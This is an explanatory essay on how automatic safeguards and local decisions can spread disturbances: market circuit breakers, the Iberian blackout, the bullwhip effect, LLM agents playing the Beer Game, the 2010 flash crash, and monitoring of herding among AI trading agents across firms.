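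That last assumption matters most. While the market is open, an optimist with $100,000 of her own can safely borrow another $100,000, because she can sell as the price falls. Once it closes she cannot sell, and more bad news could ruin her, so she must repay the loan before the halt by selling shares to pessimists. They pay only what they think the shares are worth, so the price at the halt reflects their view. As the threshold approaches, that low price has more effect on what everyone will pay, and each piece of bad news moves the price further. Volatility and trading activity rise sharply, and the halt becomes more likely.

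A trading halt reduces investors' welfare if they trade mainly to share risk, but can increase it if they are mostly speculating irrationally, according to an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are “circuit breakers” overrated?* (2023).

The basic model fits a halt that ends the trading day better than a 15-minute pause, after which the optimist could sell again. It also leaves out much of what a pause is for, such as allowing time to correct a false report or for a buyer to find the money. The model therefore gives a good reason to expect a magnet effect but cannot show that markets would be better off without circuit breakers. Chen and colleagues say that market data support its predictions, though other researchers disagree about the US halts of 2020.

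### China's four days

On Monday 4 January 2016, China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker based on the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen. A 5 per cent fall stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 per cent fall ended it for the day. The index fell 5 per cent that afternoon and was down 7 per cent about six minutes after trading resumed. On Thursday it fell 5 per cent within 15 minutes of the opening and reached 7 per cent about two minutes after the pause. The authorities suspended the rule that evening. Hui Chen, one of the economists behind the model, told MIT Sloan that it was "clearly not a successful experiment", but asked whether a different design could have prevented the failure.

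The thresholds were so close together that, after the first pause, a further fall of two percentage points would lock traders in until the next day. If the index typically moves by two points over the rest of a session, the formula above gives a 32 per cent chance that it will fall that far by luck alone. The US thresholds of 7 and 13 per cent are six points apart, which reduces the chance to about 0.3 per cent.

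The United States had already made this mistake. When trading resumed after the first market-wide halt, in October 1997, the Dow fell another 200 points in 24 minutes and reached the second threshold, which closed the market for the day with the index down 7.2 per cent. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which the US exchanges wrote at the SEC's request, recounts the view that the narrow gap between the two thresholds and the prospect of an early close may have added to the selling.

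The best comparison for the Chinese halts is with the weeks after the circuit breaker was suspended. The CSI 300 fell by about 5 per cent on 11 January and 6 per cent on 26 January. Trading continued on both days, and neither fall reached 7 per cent. This suggests that the circuit breaker made a 5 per cent fall worse, but the comparison is between only two pairs of days, and the news was different. In the week of the halts, investors were worried about the falling yuan and the end of a ban on sales by large shareholders. Wang, Kim and colleagues (2024) also studied how the halts affected the separate market in B shares, which trade in foreign currency, and judged the halts negatively in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*. None of this shows how a Chinese circuit breaker with wider thresholds would have performed.

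### Funds without prices on 24 August 2015

An exchange-traded fund typically holds a basket of shares. If the fund becomes cheaper than its basket, dealers buy the fund and sell the shares, which brings the two prices back together. Markets Media's *SEC Eyes LULD* reports a warning that this process can fail if trading in the shares becomes disorderly or dealers withdraw.

On Monday 24 August 2015 it broke down for many funds. The SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015) records that SPY, a heavily traded fund that tracks the S&P 500, was already down more than 5 per cent before the market opened. The New York exchange opens some shares partly by hand on volatile days. By 9:35 it had opened trading in only 38 per cent of the S&P 500 companies it lists, according to a summary of the SEC's findings in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*. The shares it had not yet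 opened were trading on other exchanges, but dealers had less reliable prices than usual.

Software paused trading in individual securities 1,278 times on August 24, 2015. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports that 1,058 of these pauses were in 327 exchange-traded products, and that about 80 per cent of such products had none. The SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017) presents the consulting firm Cornerstone Research's analysis of 462 funds. Trading was paused in 90 of them, though the covering memo mistakenly gives 90 as the number without pauses. Fifty funds had more than four pauses, and one had 11. Only one of the 48 most heavily traded funds had a pause, compared with 66 of the 287 least traded.

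*Key Findings On SEC's Aug. 24 Data Dump* (Nadig, 2015) reports that about 60 per cent of the day's pauses came while prices were rising from their lows. Suppose panic has pushed a $40 fund down to $30, and its price may rise only 10 per cent before trading pauses. If each auction reopens the fund no higher than the old limit, trading must pause at $33, $36.30 and $39.93 on the way back to $40. These three pauses would keep the fund underpriced for at least 15 minutes, even though the rule is meant to prevent absurd prices.

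Three funds that track the S&P 500 can be compared because they hold nearly the same shares. The prices of SPY and a Vanguard fund stayed close to the price of S&P 500 futures, and the gap between their buying and selling prices widened to about six times normal. The third fund, IVV, paused twice, and between the pauses its gap widened to more than 250 times normal. But the software paused IVV because something had already gone wrong with its price, so the pauses may have made the trouble worse or may only have been a symptom of it. Options on paused funds also went longer without firm prices, even after Cornerstone excluded the pauses, but this could have the same two explanations. Cornerstone described its work as exploratory.

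The market-wide circuit breaker did not trigger that day because the official index still used Friday's closing prices for New York shares that had not yet opened. The index showed a fall of at most 5.2 per cent, while the shares in SPY had lost about 8 per cent at current trading prices. With live prices, the index would probably have crossed the 7 per cent threshold. It is unclear whether a halt would have helped, because SPY was back above its opening price by 9:40. A 15-minute halt might have kept investors from selling at the bottom, or it might have delayed the recovery.

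### The four halts of March 2020

The American halts of March 2020 left much better records. The working group reported these figures for the S&P 500, measured from the previous day's close:

| Date | Time of the halt | Lowest point that day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 | −8.01 per cent | −7.6 per cent |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 | −9.58 per cent | −9.5 per cent |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 | −12.18 per cent | −12 per cent |
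| 18 March | 12:56:17 | −9.83 per cent | −5.2 per cent |

The index fell further after every halt but never reached the second threshold, at 13 per cent.

The MWCB Working Group compared the days with halts to the calm market of January 2020 and to the other, turbulent trading days between 24 February and 1 May. After each restart, the second-to-second swings in quoted prices soon fell to about the level of the other turbulent days. On the three days with early halts, the opening and reopening auctions together traded about as many shares as an ordinary opening auction in January. The group concluded that the halts appeared to have calmed the market without harm.

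But prices often become calmer after their worst moment even if trading never stops. The four days were also among the most turbulent of the period, so the other days are a poor guide to what would have happened without a halt. The working group consisted of the exchanges and FINRA, with advisers from six trading and investment firms, so it was judging a system its own members ran or used. The SEC was more cautious and called the evidence of a calming effect inconclusive.

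The group also found no magnet effect, which would bring the index to the halt threshold sooner. It argued that 7 per cent did not seem to be a special level, because the index turned back on 11 March after falling 6.07 per cent, and on the other days it kept falling after the halt. The first point is fair, though it is a single case. The second is weaker, because falls after a halt are little evidence of whether the index reached the threshold sooner than it otherwise would have.

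The findings of other studies differ. The World Federation of Exchanges, a trade body, found that traders tended to trade less aggressively just before the halts. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy noted that prices appeared to fall faster as they neared the threshold. Both could be right, since prices can fall quickly without aggressive selling if buyers withdraw. But researchers are studying these days because the index fell 7 per cent, so they should expect steep falls just before the halts.

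Three of the halts came within six minutes of the opening, which left little time for a magnet effect to develop. On 18 March the market started falling at about 10:45 and took more than two hours to reach the threshold. Between 12:50 and 12:55, the number of shares available at the best prices was about the same as in January for most types of security. This is evidence against the idea that buyers were withdrawing as the market neared the threshold. But quoted prices swung more than usual in the last five minutes before the halt, and one afternoon is too little evidence to settle the question.

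*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* compared changes in trading around the halts. Volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices increased just after trading resumed. But trading volume also rose, and people bought more of the shares that had fallen furthest. Buyers apparently returned, though they were unsure what to pay. No US share traded through a halt, so any such study needs a comparison other than US shares trading at the same time.

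### Forced sales on crypto exchanges

On 10 October 2025, crypto exchanges faced a crash with software that kept trading and closed customers' positions by force. A customer with $10,000 can often use it to bet $100,000 on the price of bitcoin. A 10 per cent fall would wipe out her money, so the exchange's software sells her position before that happens. This protects the exchange, but the sale pushes the price down towards the point where the software must sell the next customer's position. If each dollar of forced sales causes another *r* dollars of them, with *r* below 1, the total is

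$$1 + r + r^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-r}$$

One dollar of initial forced sales grows to a total of two dollars when *r* is 0.5 and ten dollars when *r* is 0.9. When *r* is 1 or above, the sales continue until outside buyers step in or the software has nothing left to sell.

That evening President Trump announced an additional 100 per cent tariff on Chinese goods, and bitcoin fell by more than a tenth within hours. The data firm CoinGlass counted over $19 billion of forced closures in 24 hours, affecting more than 1.6 million traders. This unofficial count relies on data published by the exchanges, and CoinGlass said the real total was probably higher because Binance, the largest exchange, reported at most one forced closure per second. The figure measures the size of the bets, including borrowed money, rather than customers' losses.

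Several exchanges also used automatic deleveraging. If nobody will take over a losing position at a price that covers the loss, and the exchange's insurance fund cannot cover it either, the software closes the winning positions of customers who bet the other way. This keeps the loss from bankrupting the exchange and adds no sales to the market. But suppose a customer owns $1 million of bitcoin and has bet the same amount on a fall, so that her gains and losses offset each other. If the software closes her bet, she will lose money if bitcoin falls further, so she may sell her bitcoin.

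The token USDe, which is designed to be worth a dollar, fell to about 65 cents on Binance but stayed near a dollar on some other markets. Binance valued customers' collateral at the price on its own market, so some customers lost positions because of a price that existed almost nowhere else. Binance later paid about $283 million in compensation. It says the token fell only after the wider market had reached its low. If so, the token's fall did not cause the crash. The gap between markets shows that one exchange's price was a bad trigger for forced sales, but not how much of bitcoin's fall came from forced sales and how much from the tariff news. An investigator would need each exchange's full record of orders to separate the two.

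### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

In Spain and Portugal, automatic protections spread a disturbance across an entire grid. The resulting blackout was the first in any part of the European grid to be caused by excessive voltage, according to *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a briefing by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators.

Voltage depends largely on reactive power, which flows back and forth in an alternating-current grid without doing useful work. Too much of it raises the voltage. A long transmission line both produces and absorbs it, and the surplus is roughly

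$$Q = B V^2 - X I^2$$

where *V* is the voltage, *I* the current, and *B* and *X* are properties of the line. Suppose a busy line produces 60 units and absorbs 50, which leaves a surplus of 10. If the current halves, the line absorbs only 12.5 units and the surplus rises to 47.5. Lightly loaded lines therefore push the voltage up, and the grid needs power stations or devices called shunt reactors to absorb the surplus.

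Earlier that day, grid operators had noticed power swinging back and forth between Spain and the rest of Europe. They reduced exports and reconnected lines, which stopped the swings but raised the voltage, as Power Magazine explains. Operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors while the voltage was low. Then the protections acted in this order:

| Time | What disconnected | Effect on voltage |
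|---|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 megawatts of generation in Granada, after a transformer tripped | Rose, because the plants no longer absorbed reactive power |
| 12:33:16 | 727 megawatts of solar generation in Badajoz | Rose further |
| 12:33:17 | 928 megawatts of solar and wind generation in five provinces | Rose further |
| From 12:33:19 | Pumps and ordinary customers, through load shedding in Spain and Portugal | Probably pushed upwards again |
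| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco | Spain and Portugal were cut off from the other grids |

By 12:33:24 the Spanish grid had collapsed, according to Red Eléctrica, its operator.

Generators disconnect at high voltage to protect their equipment. Many of these plants had been absorbing reactive power, which holds voltage down, so their disconnection raised the voltage for the rest. Losing their output also reduced the load on the transmission lines, which raised the voltage further. Some rooftop solar panels also switched off in response to the high voltage. ENTSO-E found that many protection settings broke the rules or did not suit the grid. Spain also allowed its 400-kilovolt lines to run at up to 435 kilovolts, compared with 420 in Portugal, and 435 is not far below the level at which generators disconnect.

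Load shedding then responded to the falling frequency, as it had in Britain in 2019. Disconnecting customers is the right response to a shortage of power, but it also reduces the load on the lines and removes equipment that absorbs reactive power, both of which can raise voltage. ENTSO-E says load shedding could not stop the blackout because the problem was overvoltage, and it lists the further loss of absorption by customers and generators as part of the collapse. Load shedding therefore probably made the voltage problem worse, though it did not start the blackout. ENTSO-E's briefing includes no calculation of what would have happened without it.

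The investigators calculated that Spain would still have lost its connection to the European grid with much more inertia, the energy stored in spinning generators, according to UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout*, which cites their final report. Some commentators had blamed the blackout on a lack of inertia.

Connecting more shunt reactors would have been useful, but operators had to do it by hand. About 58 per cent of Spain's reactor capacity was connected at 12:32, and only 27 seconds passed between the first of these generator disconnections and the collapse. Red Eléctrica (2025) argues that reactors could not have replaced the continuous voltage control that some power stations were obliged to provide. The company has an interest in blaming the power stations, but ENTSO-E also found that some of them had not met the requirements. Most importantly, many wind and solar plants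 absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output and did not adjust when the voltage changed.

### Triggers, pauses and restarts

A good trigger measures the harm itself, with current data. In Spain the relays reacted to frequency when the main problem was voltage, and ENTSO-E now wants national defence plans to cover fast voltage changes. ENTSO-E's own incident scale also excluded the high voltage in Spain, because it lasted 16 seconds and the scale counts only high voltages that last more than 30, according to the chapter reproduced in *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026).

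A market-wide threshold should also be hard to reach. The S&P 500 has fallen 7 per cent within a day only 16 times since 1962. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* proposes halting trading at a set level of volatility instead of a set price. This weakens the magnet effect in its model, because traders have no fixed price to race towards. But the idea needs testing in a real market, since traders might learn to watch volatility instead.

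Designers should find out what a component does for the rest of the system before they let software disconnect it. Stopping a faulty trading program mostly removes bad orders, whereas disconnecting a solar plant that is absorbing reactive power takes away protection that its neighbours depend on. An intervention must also be large enough to stop the disturbance. In July 2025, part of the Czech grid was cut off from the rest with far too little generation for its customers. Load shedding was the right kind of response, but it could not stop the frequency from falling, and the area lost power immediately, according to ENTSO-E's *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026).

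A pause has to last long enough for prices to settle. InvestmentNews' *ETF scrutiny continues after chaos of Aug. 24* quotes a complaint that the five-minute pauses in 2015 were too short, so some funds stopped trading again almost immediately. But in Chen and colleagues' model, investors rush to sell if they fear a long closure. The short, extendable pauses that US exchanges now use are a sensible compromise.

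The automatic extensions and wider price limits for reopening auctions were introduced after the trouble of August 2015, according to NYSE's *Strengthening U.S. equity*. Another change put the exchange that lists a share in charge of reopening it, to reduce repeated pauses, according to the Federal Register's *Joint Industry Plan; Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness* (2017). In March 2020, funds whose reopening auctions had such extensions were less likely to pause again soon afterwards than funds without them. The exchanges list different funds, so the difference may not be due to the extensions alone, but Nasdaq has since added extensions too. Since October 2020, S&P 500 futures have also resumed trading five minutes before shares do after a 15-minute halt, which gives dealers a price to work from.

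Restarting a power grid is much harder than reopening a stock market. In March 2020, every share in the S&P 500 was trading again within half an hour of the halt. After the Iberian blackout, restoring power took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain, according to Digital Substation. Fairly weak evidence is therefore enough to justify halting trading, but a power plant should stay connected during a brief voltage rise for as long as its equipment can safely tolerate it.

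## Can an overseer of one part see trouble that arises between parts?

In the Iberian blackout, each solar plant that disconnected at high voltage was protecting its own equipment. An engineer watching only that plant would have seen the protection work as intended. The danger came from many plants disconnecting within seconds. Supply chains and markets can fail in the same way, through decisions that each look sensible to the people responsible for them.

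### How ordinary orders turn into large swings

Parents buy nappies at a fairly steady rate. But executives at Procter & Gamble, which makes Pampers, noticed that shops' orders to wholesalers fluctuated a good deal, and the orders the company received varied even more. They named this the bullwhip effect, according to *The Bullwhip Effect* by Chen, Drezner and colleagues.

Orders can vary more than sales partly because of forecasting. Suppose a garden shop sells 100 bags of compost a week. Its software forecasts weekly sales by averaging the last five weeks, and keeps two weeks of forecast sales in stock, counting bags on the shelves and on order. One week the shop sells 150 bags. The forecast rises by 10 and the stock target by 20, so the software orders 170 bags, 150 to replace those sold and 20 to raise the stock. Sales then return to 100. Five weeks later the busy week drops out of the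 average, the target falls by 20, and the software orders 80.

Customers bought 50 extra bags only once, but the wholesaler, which uses the same rule, sees only the shop's orders. It orders 198 bags in response to the shop's order for 170, and 44 in response to the order for 80. The manufacturer in turn orders materials for 237 bags. Five weeks later its rule gives a negative order, which means returning materials for 18 bags.

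A reviewer would struggle to object to any of this, because the shop did sell 150 bags and the wholesaler did receive an order for 170. If each firm required approval for orders of more than twice the usual quantity, as the garden company does, only the manufacturer's order would reach a person. She would see strong demand from the wholesaler but could not know that it came from one busy week in one shop.

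Write *D* for weekly sales, *q* for the shop's order, *p* for the number of weeks in the average and *L* for the delivery delay, which is also the number of weeks the stock has to cover. The rule is then

$$q_t = \left(1+\frac{L}{p}\right)D_{t-1} - \frac{L}{p}\,D_{t-p-1}$$

If sales in different weeks are independent, the variances of the two terms add up. This gives the bound in Chen, Drezner and colleagues (2000), *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain*:

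$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(q)}{\operatorname{Var}(D)} \;\ge\; 1+\frac{2L}{p}+\frac{2L^2}{p^2}$$

With *L* = 2 and *p* = 5, the variance of orders is at least 2.12 times the variance of sales. The compost shop's ratio is exactly 2.12 because it holds no safety stock. Firms that hold safety stock usually re-estimate how much they need, which adds variation. In his lecture slides, *Analysis of Inventory Models with Limited Demand Information*, Simchi-Levi, one of the researchers behind the bound, gives the extra amount for normally distributed sales. A safety stock of two standard deviations would raise the ratio from 2.12 to at least 2.44.

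When each firm sees only its customer's orders, the variance ratios of the stages multiply. After three stages, the variance of orders is at least 2.12³, or about 9.5, times the variance of sales. In the compost example it is about 13.5 times, because the orders a wholesaler receives are no longer independent from week to week.

### Sharing the sales figures

An obvious remedy is to let every firm see what customers buy. All three can then use the same forecast, and the delays add up instead of the ratios multiplying. The total delay is six weeks, so the ratio after three stages is

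$$1+\frac{2\times 6}{5}+\frac{2\times 6^2}{5^2} = 6.28$$

This is a large improvement, but it does not fully solve the problem. The manufacturer still orders materials for 210 bags after the busy week and for 40 bags five weeks later, because all three firms raise their stock targets in response to the same news and then lower them together.

Smoother forecasts would help more here. If each firm averaged ten weeks instead of five, the ratio in the compost example would be about 3.75 without shared sales figures and 2.92 with them. A firm that never changed its stock target would not amplify swings at all, but it would run out of compost whenever demand grew permanently. A ten-week average has a milder version of this problem because it responds more slowly to lasting changes. Someone has to choose between steady orders and quick reactions, and a wholesaler who chooses for itself has little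 reason to consider the costs its orders impose on the manufacturer.

The formulas also leave out some causes of the bullwhip effect, such as batch ordering and price promotions that make customers buy early. Shops that expect a shortage may also inflate their orders because they know the supplier will divide the available stock according to order size. A buyer who overrides her software to do this may help her shop, but she makes the supplier's information less accurate. The model also assumes that firms can return surplus stock at no cost, but Chen, Drezner and colleagues found in simulations that this assumption made little difference.

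### AI agents in the Beer Game

The Beer Game, a teaching exercise from the 1960s, lets people experience these delays. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory, and each decides only how much to order every week. They pay for unsold stock and for orders they cannot fill. Players cannot talk to each other, shipments usually take two weeks, and only the retailer sees what customers want. Many players forget the beer that is already on its way and order it again.

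Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, gave all four roles to AI agents and compared their costs with those of more than 100 students from 12 classes at Georgia Tech. The best configuration used a small open model, Qwen-3 4B, with a budget cap, shared demand data and improved instructions. Its costs were up to 80 per cent below the students', but the same model without any of these additions still had costs 77 per cent lower. Costs were 33 per cent lower than the students' with OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and about twice as high with the older GPT-4o mini. The choice of model therefore accounted for most of the difference. Long and colleagues cite earlier research in which experienced managers did about as well as students.

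Each model's costs varied widely around its average. Each played the 25-week game 30 times, with identical customers, rules and instructions. GPT-5 mini's average cost was 3,927, but its worst run cost 8,644, which is probably more than the students' average, judging by the percentages. The standard deviation was 26 per cent of the mean for Qwen-3, 45 per cent for GPT-5 mini and 52 per cent for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick.

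Long and colleagues call the growth of this inconsistency the "agent bullwhip". To measure it, they compare an agent's order in a given week, such as week 15, across all 30 runs. The retailer's orders barely differed from run to run, the wholesaler's differed more, and the distributor's and factory's differed most. The differences also grew during the game, because an odd order in week 3 changes the stock and unfilled orders that every later decision depends on.

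They separate two sources of variation in an order *q*:

$$\operatorname{Var}(q) = \operatorname{Var}_D\bigl(\mathbb{E}[q \mid D]\bigr) + \mathbb{E}_D\bigl[\operatorname{Var}(q \mid D)\bigr]$$

The first term is the variation due to customer demand *D*, and the second is the variation that remains when demand is the same every time. Sharing sales figures mainly reduces the first. When the researchers held demand at four units a week, making the first term zero, orders still became more variable up the chain.

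A retailer's overseer would hardly notice this problem. The factory's overseer would see strange orders, but from only one run, and could easily attribute them to changes in customer demand. Someone has to run all four agents together many times on the same demand to find out how much the agents themselves contribute.

### Budget caps and training

Long and colleagues tried to fix agents' inconsistent answers by asking for 10 or 100 answers per decision and using the most common one, but neither number made the orders reliable. Taking the most common answer does not correct a mistake that most of the answers share. They concluded that the agents lacked a stable ordering policy and made systematic mistakes, such as overreacting to unfilled orders.

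A budget cap worked much better. It limited the agents' total spending to twice total customer demand, so an agent that ran out of beer could not respond with an enormous order. The researchers also trained Qwen-3 on simulated games, reinforcing decisions that led to lower costs than in other runs of the same game. The table gives the results over 30 runs, with the figures for the cap calculated from the percentage reductions the researchers report.

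| Version of Qwen-3 4B | Average cost | Standard deviation, as a share of the mean | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1,585 | 26 per cent | 2,847 |
| Untrained, with a budget cap | about 1,240 | 12 per cent | about 1,570 |
| Trained on all four roles | 952 | 13 per cent | 1,353 |

The cap removed about as much of the inconsistency as the training did and cost almost nothing. Its effect on this model's average cost is less certain, because Long and colleagues report a saving of 22 per cent in one comparison and only 3 per cent in another. For the other models, the cap cut average costs by 25 to 41 per cent.

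But setting the cap at twice total customer demand requires someone to know or predict that demand, and only one of the four firms, the retailer, sees any of it. Software at each firm can enforce the cap, but someone who can see the whole chain needs to choose it.

Four models, each trained separately on its own agent's costs, did worse together than the untrained model. Long and colleagues plausibly attribute this to a lack of coordination. But their successful version also judged each agent by its own costs, which worked best of the four reward schemes they tried. It differed in training one model on all four roles at once, so shared experience seems to have mattered more than a shared goal. Training four separate models on the chain's total cost would help settle the question.

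The trained agents needed only local information once the game began, which matters for firms that do not want to share their stock levels with each other every day. The firms would still have to let somebody train a model on records or simulations of the whole chain. The results come from a simple game, and the models were small ones released in 2025, so newer models may be more consistent.

### More information and more autonomy

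Researchers disagree about how much agents should know about other firms. When a central program gave the agents that week's customer purchases, costs fell for every model, by 7 to 38 per cent. A five-week history with an analysis of volatility helped GPT-4o mini a great deal, but the more advanced models did worse with it than with the current week's figure alone. Information about stock and deliveries helped little and often made the bullwhip effect worse.

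Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, found the opposite for stock data. In their version of the game, customer demand varied randomly between zero and eight units a week. Agents built on DeepSeek and GPT models still amplified the swings, and the variance of orders rose by 74 to 82 per cent. When the agents could see stocks and unfilled orders at the other firms, order variance fell in all four configurations. With GPT-5 in every role, for example, average variance fell from 31 to 14.

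The two results are not directly comparable. Jiang and colleagues measured order variance and told each agent to minimise its own costs, while Long and colleagues used different models and mainly report the chain's total cost. A company should therefore test any new data feed on its own agents. In Jiang and colleagues' simulations, the simplest benchmark, a fixed formula that followed recent demand, produced no statistically significant bullwhip effect.

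Giving agents more autonomy can also help one firm and hurt another. In *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026) scored agents' autonomy by how users delegate to, consult with and collaborate with them, then tested the score in a simulated Beer Game. Autonomy was only weakly related to costs overall, but more of it benefited firms closer to the factory and harmed those closer to the customer.

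If the same happens in real supply chains, a manufacturer that gives its agent more freedom may conclude from its own accounts that the change succeeded, while a retailer may conclude from its own that autonomy was a mistake. Neither can tell whether the whole chain gained. One simulated game is too little evidence to recommend a level of autonomy for either.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

In a market, the delays can last seconds instead of weeks. Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) reconstructed the flash crash in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) summarizes their account in detail.

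Investors were already nervous about Greek debt that day. By 2:30 p.m. the value of the orders waiting to buy E-Minis, which are futures on the S&P 500, had fallen by 55 per cent since the morning. At 2:32 a mutual fund company started to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect the shares it owned. It used an algorithm set to sell 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. In an earlier sale of this kind, the company had combined manual trading with several algorithms that also took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. This time the algorithm sold them all in about 20 minutes.

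The 9 per cent limit tied the algorithm's sales to trading volume, which looks prudent. But high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within moments and avoid holding much, bought many of the contracts and soon resold them. Each resale added to the volume, so the algorithm sold faster.

Some illustrative numbers show how strong this feedback can be. Suppose everyone else trades *B* contracts a minute, and each contract the algorithm sells changes hands *k* times within the minute, counting the original sale. If the algorithm's rate settles, it settles at

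$$x = \frac{0.09\,B}{1-0.09\,k}$$

With *B* at 10,000, the algorithm sells about 1,000 contracts a minute if the buyers keep them, 1,600 if each changes hands five times, and 9,000 if each changes hands ten times. Above about 11 times, the rate keeps rising. Nobody has established what *k* was on 6 May, but traders were reselling contracts quickly. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts and ended up with about 200 more than they started with.

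E-Mini futures fell about 3 per cent in the four minutes from 2:41, and another 1.7 per cent in the following seconds. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets, spread the fall to the stock market by buying the cheap futures and selling shares. By then the orders waiting to buy E-Minis were worth about $58 million, less than 1 per cent of the morning's level.

At 2:45:28, software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in E-Minis for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange completed no trades (Institute for Financial Markets [IFM], 2011). Some sellers withdrew and buyers came forward. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose, even though the mutual fund company's algorithm kept selling until about 2:51.

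The exchange could act because it saw every order for E-Minis, and it did not need to know why their price was falling. The timing suggests that the pause helped, but a single recovery cannot show how prices would have moved without the pause. The recovery is also poor evidence for longer halts, which have a more mixed record.

### Sensible pauses that emptied the market

The pause did not stop individual shares from falling. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares had their own software limits, which stopped their trading after a sudden price move so that staff could check what was happening. Staff reasonably wondered whether the prices were data errors, whether exchanges would later cancel only some trades, and whether a catastrophe had occurred that they had not heard about. Some firms offered worse prices and others withdrew. Some switched to manual trading, but with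 volume up almost tenfold, people could follow only a few shares.

Each pause protected the firm that used it, but together the pauses removed most of the buyers from some shares. Sell orders then matched placeholder bids of a penny, which firms had entered only to meet a duty to quote a price. Between 2:40 and 3 p.m., more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 level. The exchanges and FINRA cancelled those trades that evening. The damage was severe but narrow, since over 98 per cent of the shares traded in those 20 minutes traded within 10 per cent of their 2:40 price.

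The mutual fund company's algorithm, which the press mostly blamed, sold about 35,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45, less than half of the more than 80,000 that all long-term sellers sold in that time. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner at the time, wrote in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit". Some people in the trading industry doubted the regulators' account altogether, according to Euromoney's *Securities trading*.

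The disagreement matters less for oversight than for assigning blame. The fund company could see its own sales, a high-frequency firm could see that it held few contracts, and a share dealer could see that its safety limit had worked. The exchange had a wider view, but only of futures. Regulators needed almost five months to work out how these events were connected.

### Herding that no single firm can see

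AI agents could create a similar problem without selling to each other at all. Suppose 1,000 firms each have a trading agent that sells heavily on 5 per cent of days. Let *a* be that chance, *N* the number of agents and ρ the correlation between any two agents' decisions. The number of agents selling on a given day, *S*, has the variance

$$\operatorname{Var}(S) = N a(1-a)\bigl[1+(N-1)\rho\bigr]$$

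On average, 50 agents sell. If they decide independently, the standard deviation is about 7, and a day with 190 sellers will practically never happen. If ρ is just 0.1, the standard deviation is about 69, and such days will happen occasionally.

An overseer at one firm cannot tell these two markets apart, because her agent sells on 5 per cent of days in both. Two firms that shared their records would hardly do better. Their agents would sell on the same day about twice a year with the correlation and about once every year and a half without it, and that difference could easily be due to chance. But a regulator who counted sellers at all 1,000 firms would notice within weeks the much larger swings in the daily count that the correlation causes.

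Researchers have begun to build simulated markets where they can vary what agents have in common. In *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (Lopez-Lira, 2025), agents with different strategies, information and wealth trade through a realistic order book and consistently follow their assigned strategies. This consistency would preserve variety if owners gave their agents different instructions, but it would produce herding if many owners told their agents to sell after the same price fall. *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* (Del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes, 2025) studies feedback in which each agent's decision changes the market that the others face. *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues) includes both markets with copies of a single model and markets with a mixture of competing models. A regulator would need this comparison to judge whether dependence on one supplier is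 dangerous.

The Bank of England is helping the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) build simulations of herding as part of *Project Logos* (2026). The project will put language-model agents in charge of investment portfolios in a simulated market and compare them with managers that follow fixed rules. The partners also plan to examine behaviour under stress and try out interventions, according to the BIS project poster. When BIS last updated its description in June 2026, the work was still under way and there were no results.

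In the Beer Game experiments, copies of Qwen-3 often placed different orders in the same situation, which suggests that agents sharing a model won't necessarily make identical decisions. But the copies erred in the same direction, for example by ordering too much when they fell behind, and that is enough to make ρ positive. How large ρ would be among real trading agents is unknown.

### What monitoring across firms would need to observe

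Breeden said that the question for financial stability was becoming whether the system can "observe and contain" what firms' models do. Observing it would require tracking the right quantities. On 6 May 2010, trading volume was high just as buyers were disappearing, so an overseer who treated volume as a sign of health would have been misled. Net purchases and unfilled buy orders were more accurate measures. The equivalents in a supply chain are customers' actual purchases and the goods already on order, because a large order may reflect neither.

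A monitor would also need to know what firms' software will do next. If ten dealers who provide most of the buying in a share will all pause after a 5 per cent fall, the danger exists before the price moves but doesn't appear in any trading record. A regulator could collect these thresholds and add up how much buying would vanish at each price. It could also ask which firms use the same model, data supplier or standard instructions. Firms would reasonably worry about leaks, since a trader who knew the thresholds could push a price down to trigger them.

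Records of past behaviour are also limited because they contain only one version of each day, and the agent bullwhip appears only when the same day is repeated many times. Firms would therefore have to make their agents available for joint tests or provide good simulations of them. Breeden mentioned a possible "digital twin" of the financial system for simulating how participants interact. She also pointed to the Bank's existing exercises, in which firms respond over several rounds as they learn what others have done. Such an exercise could have shown in advance that dealers would pause at the same time, provided that it included a fall as fast as the one in 2010.

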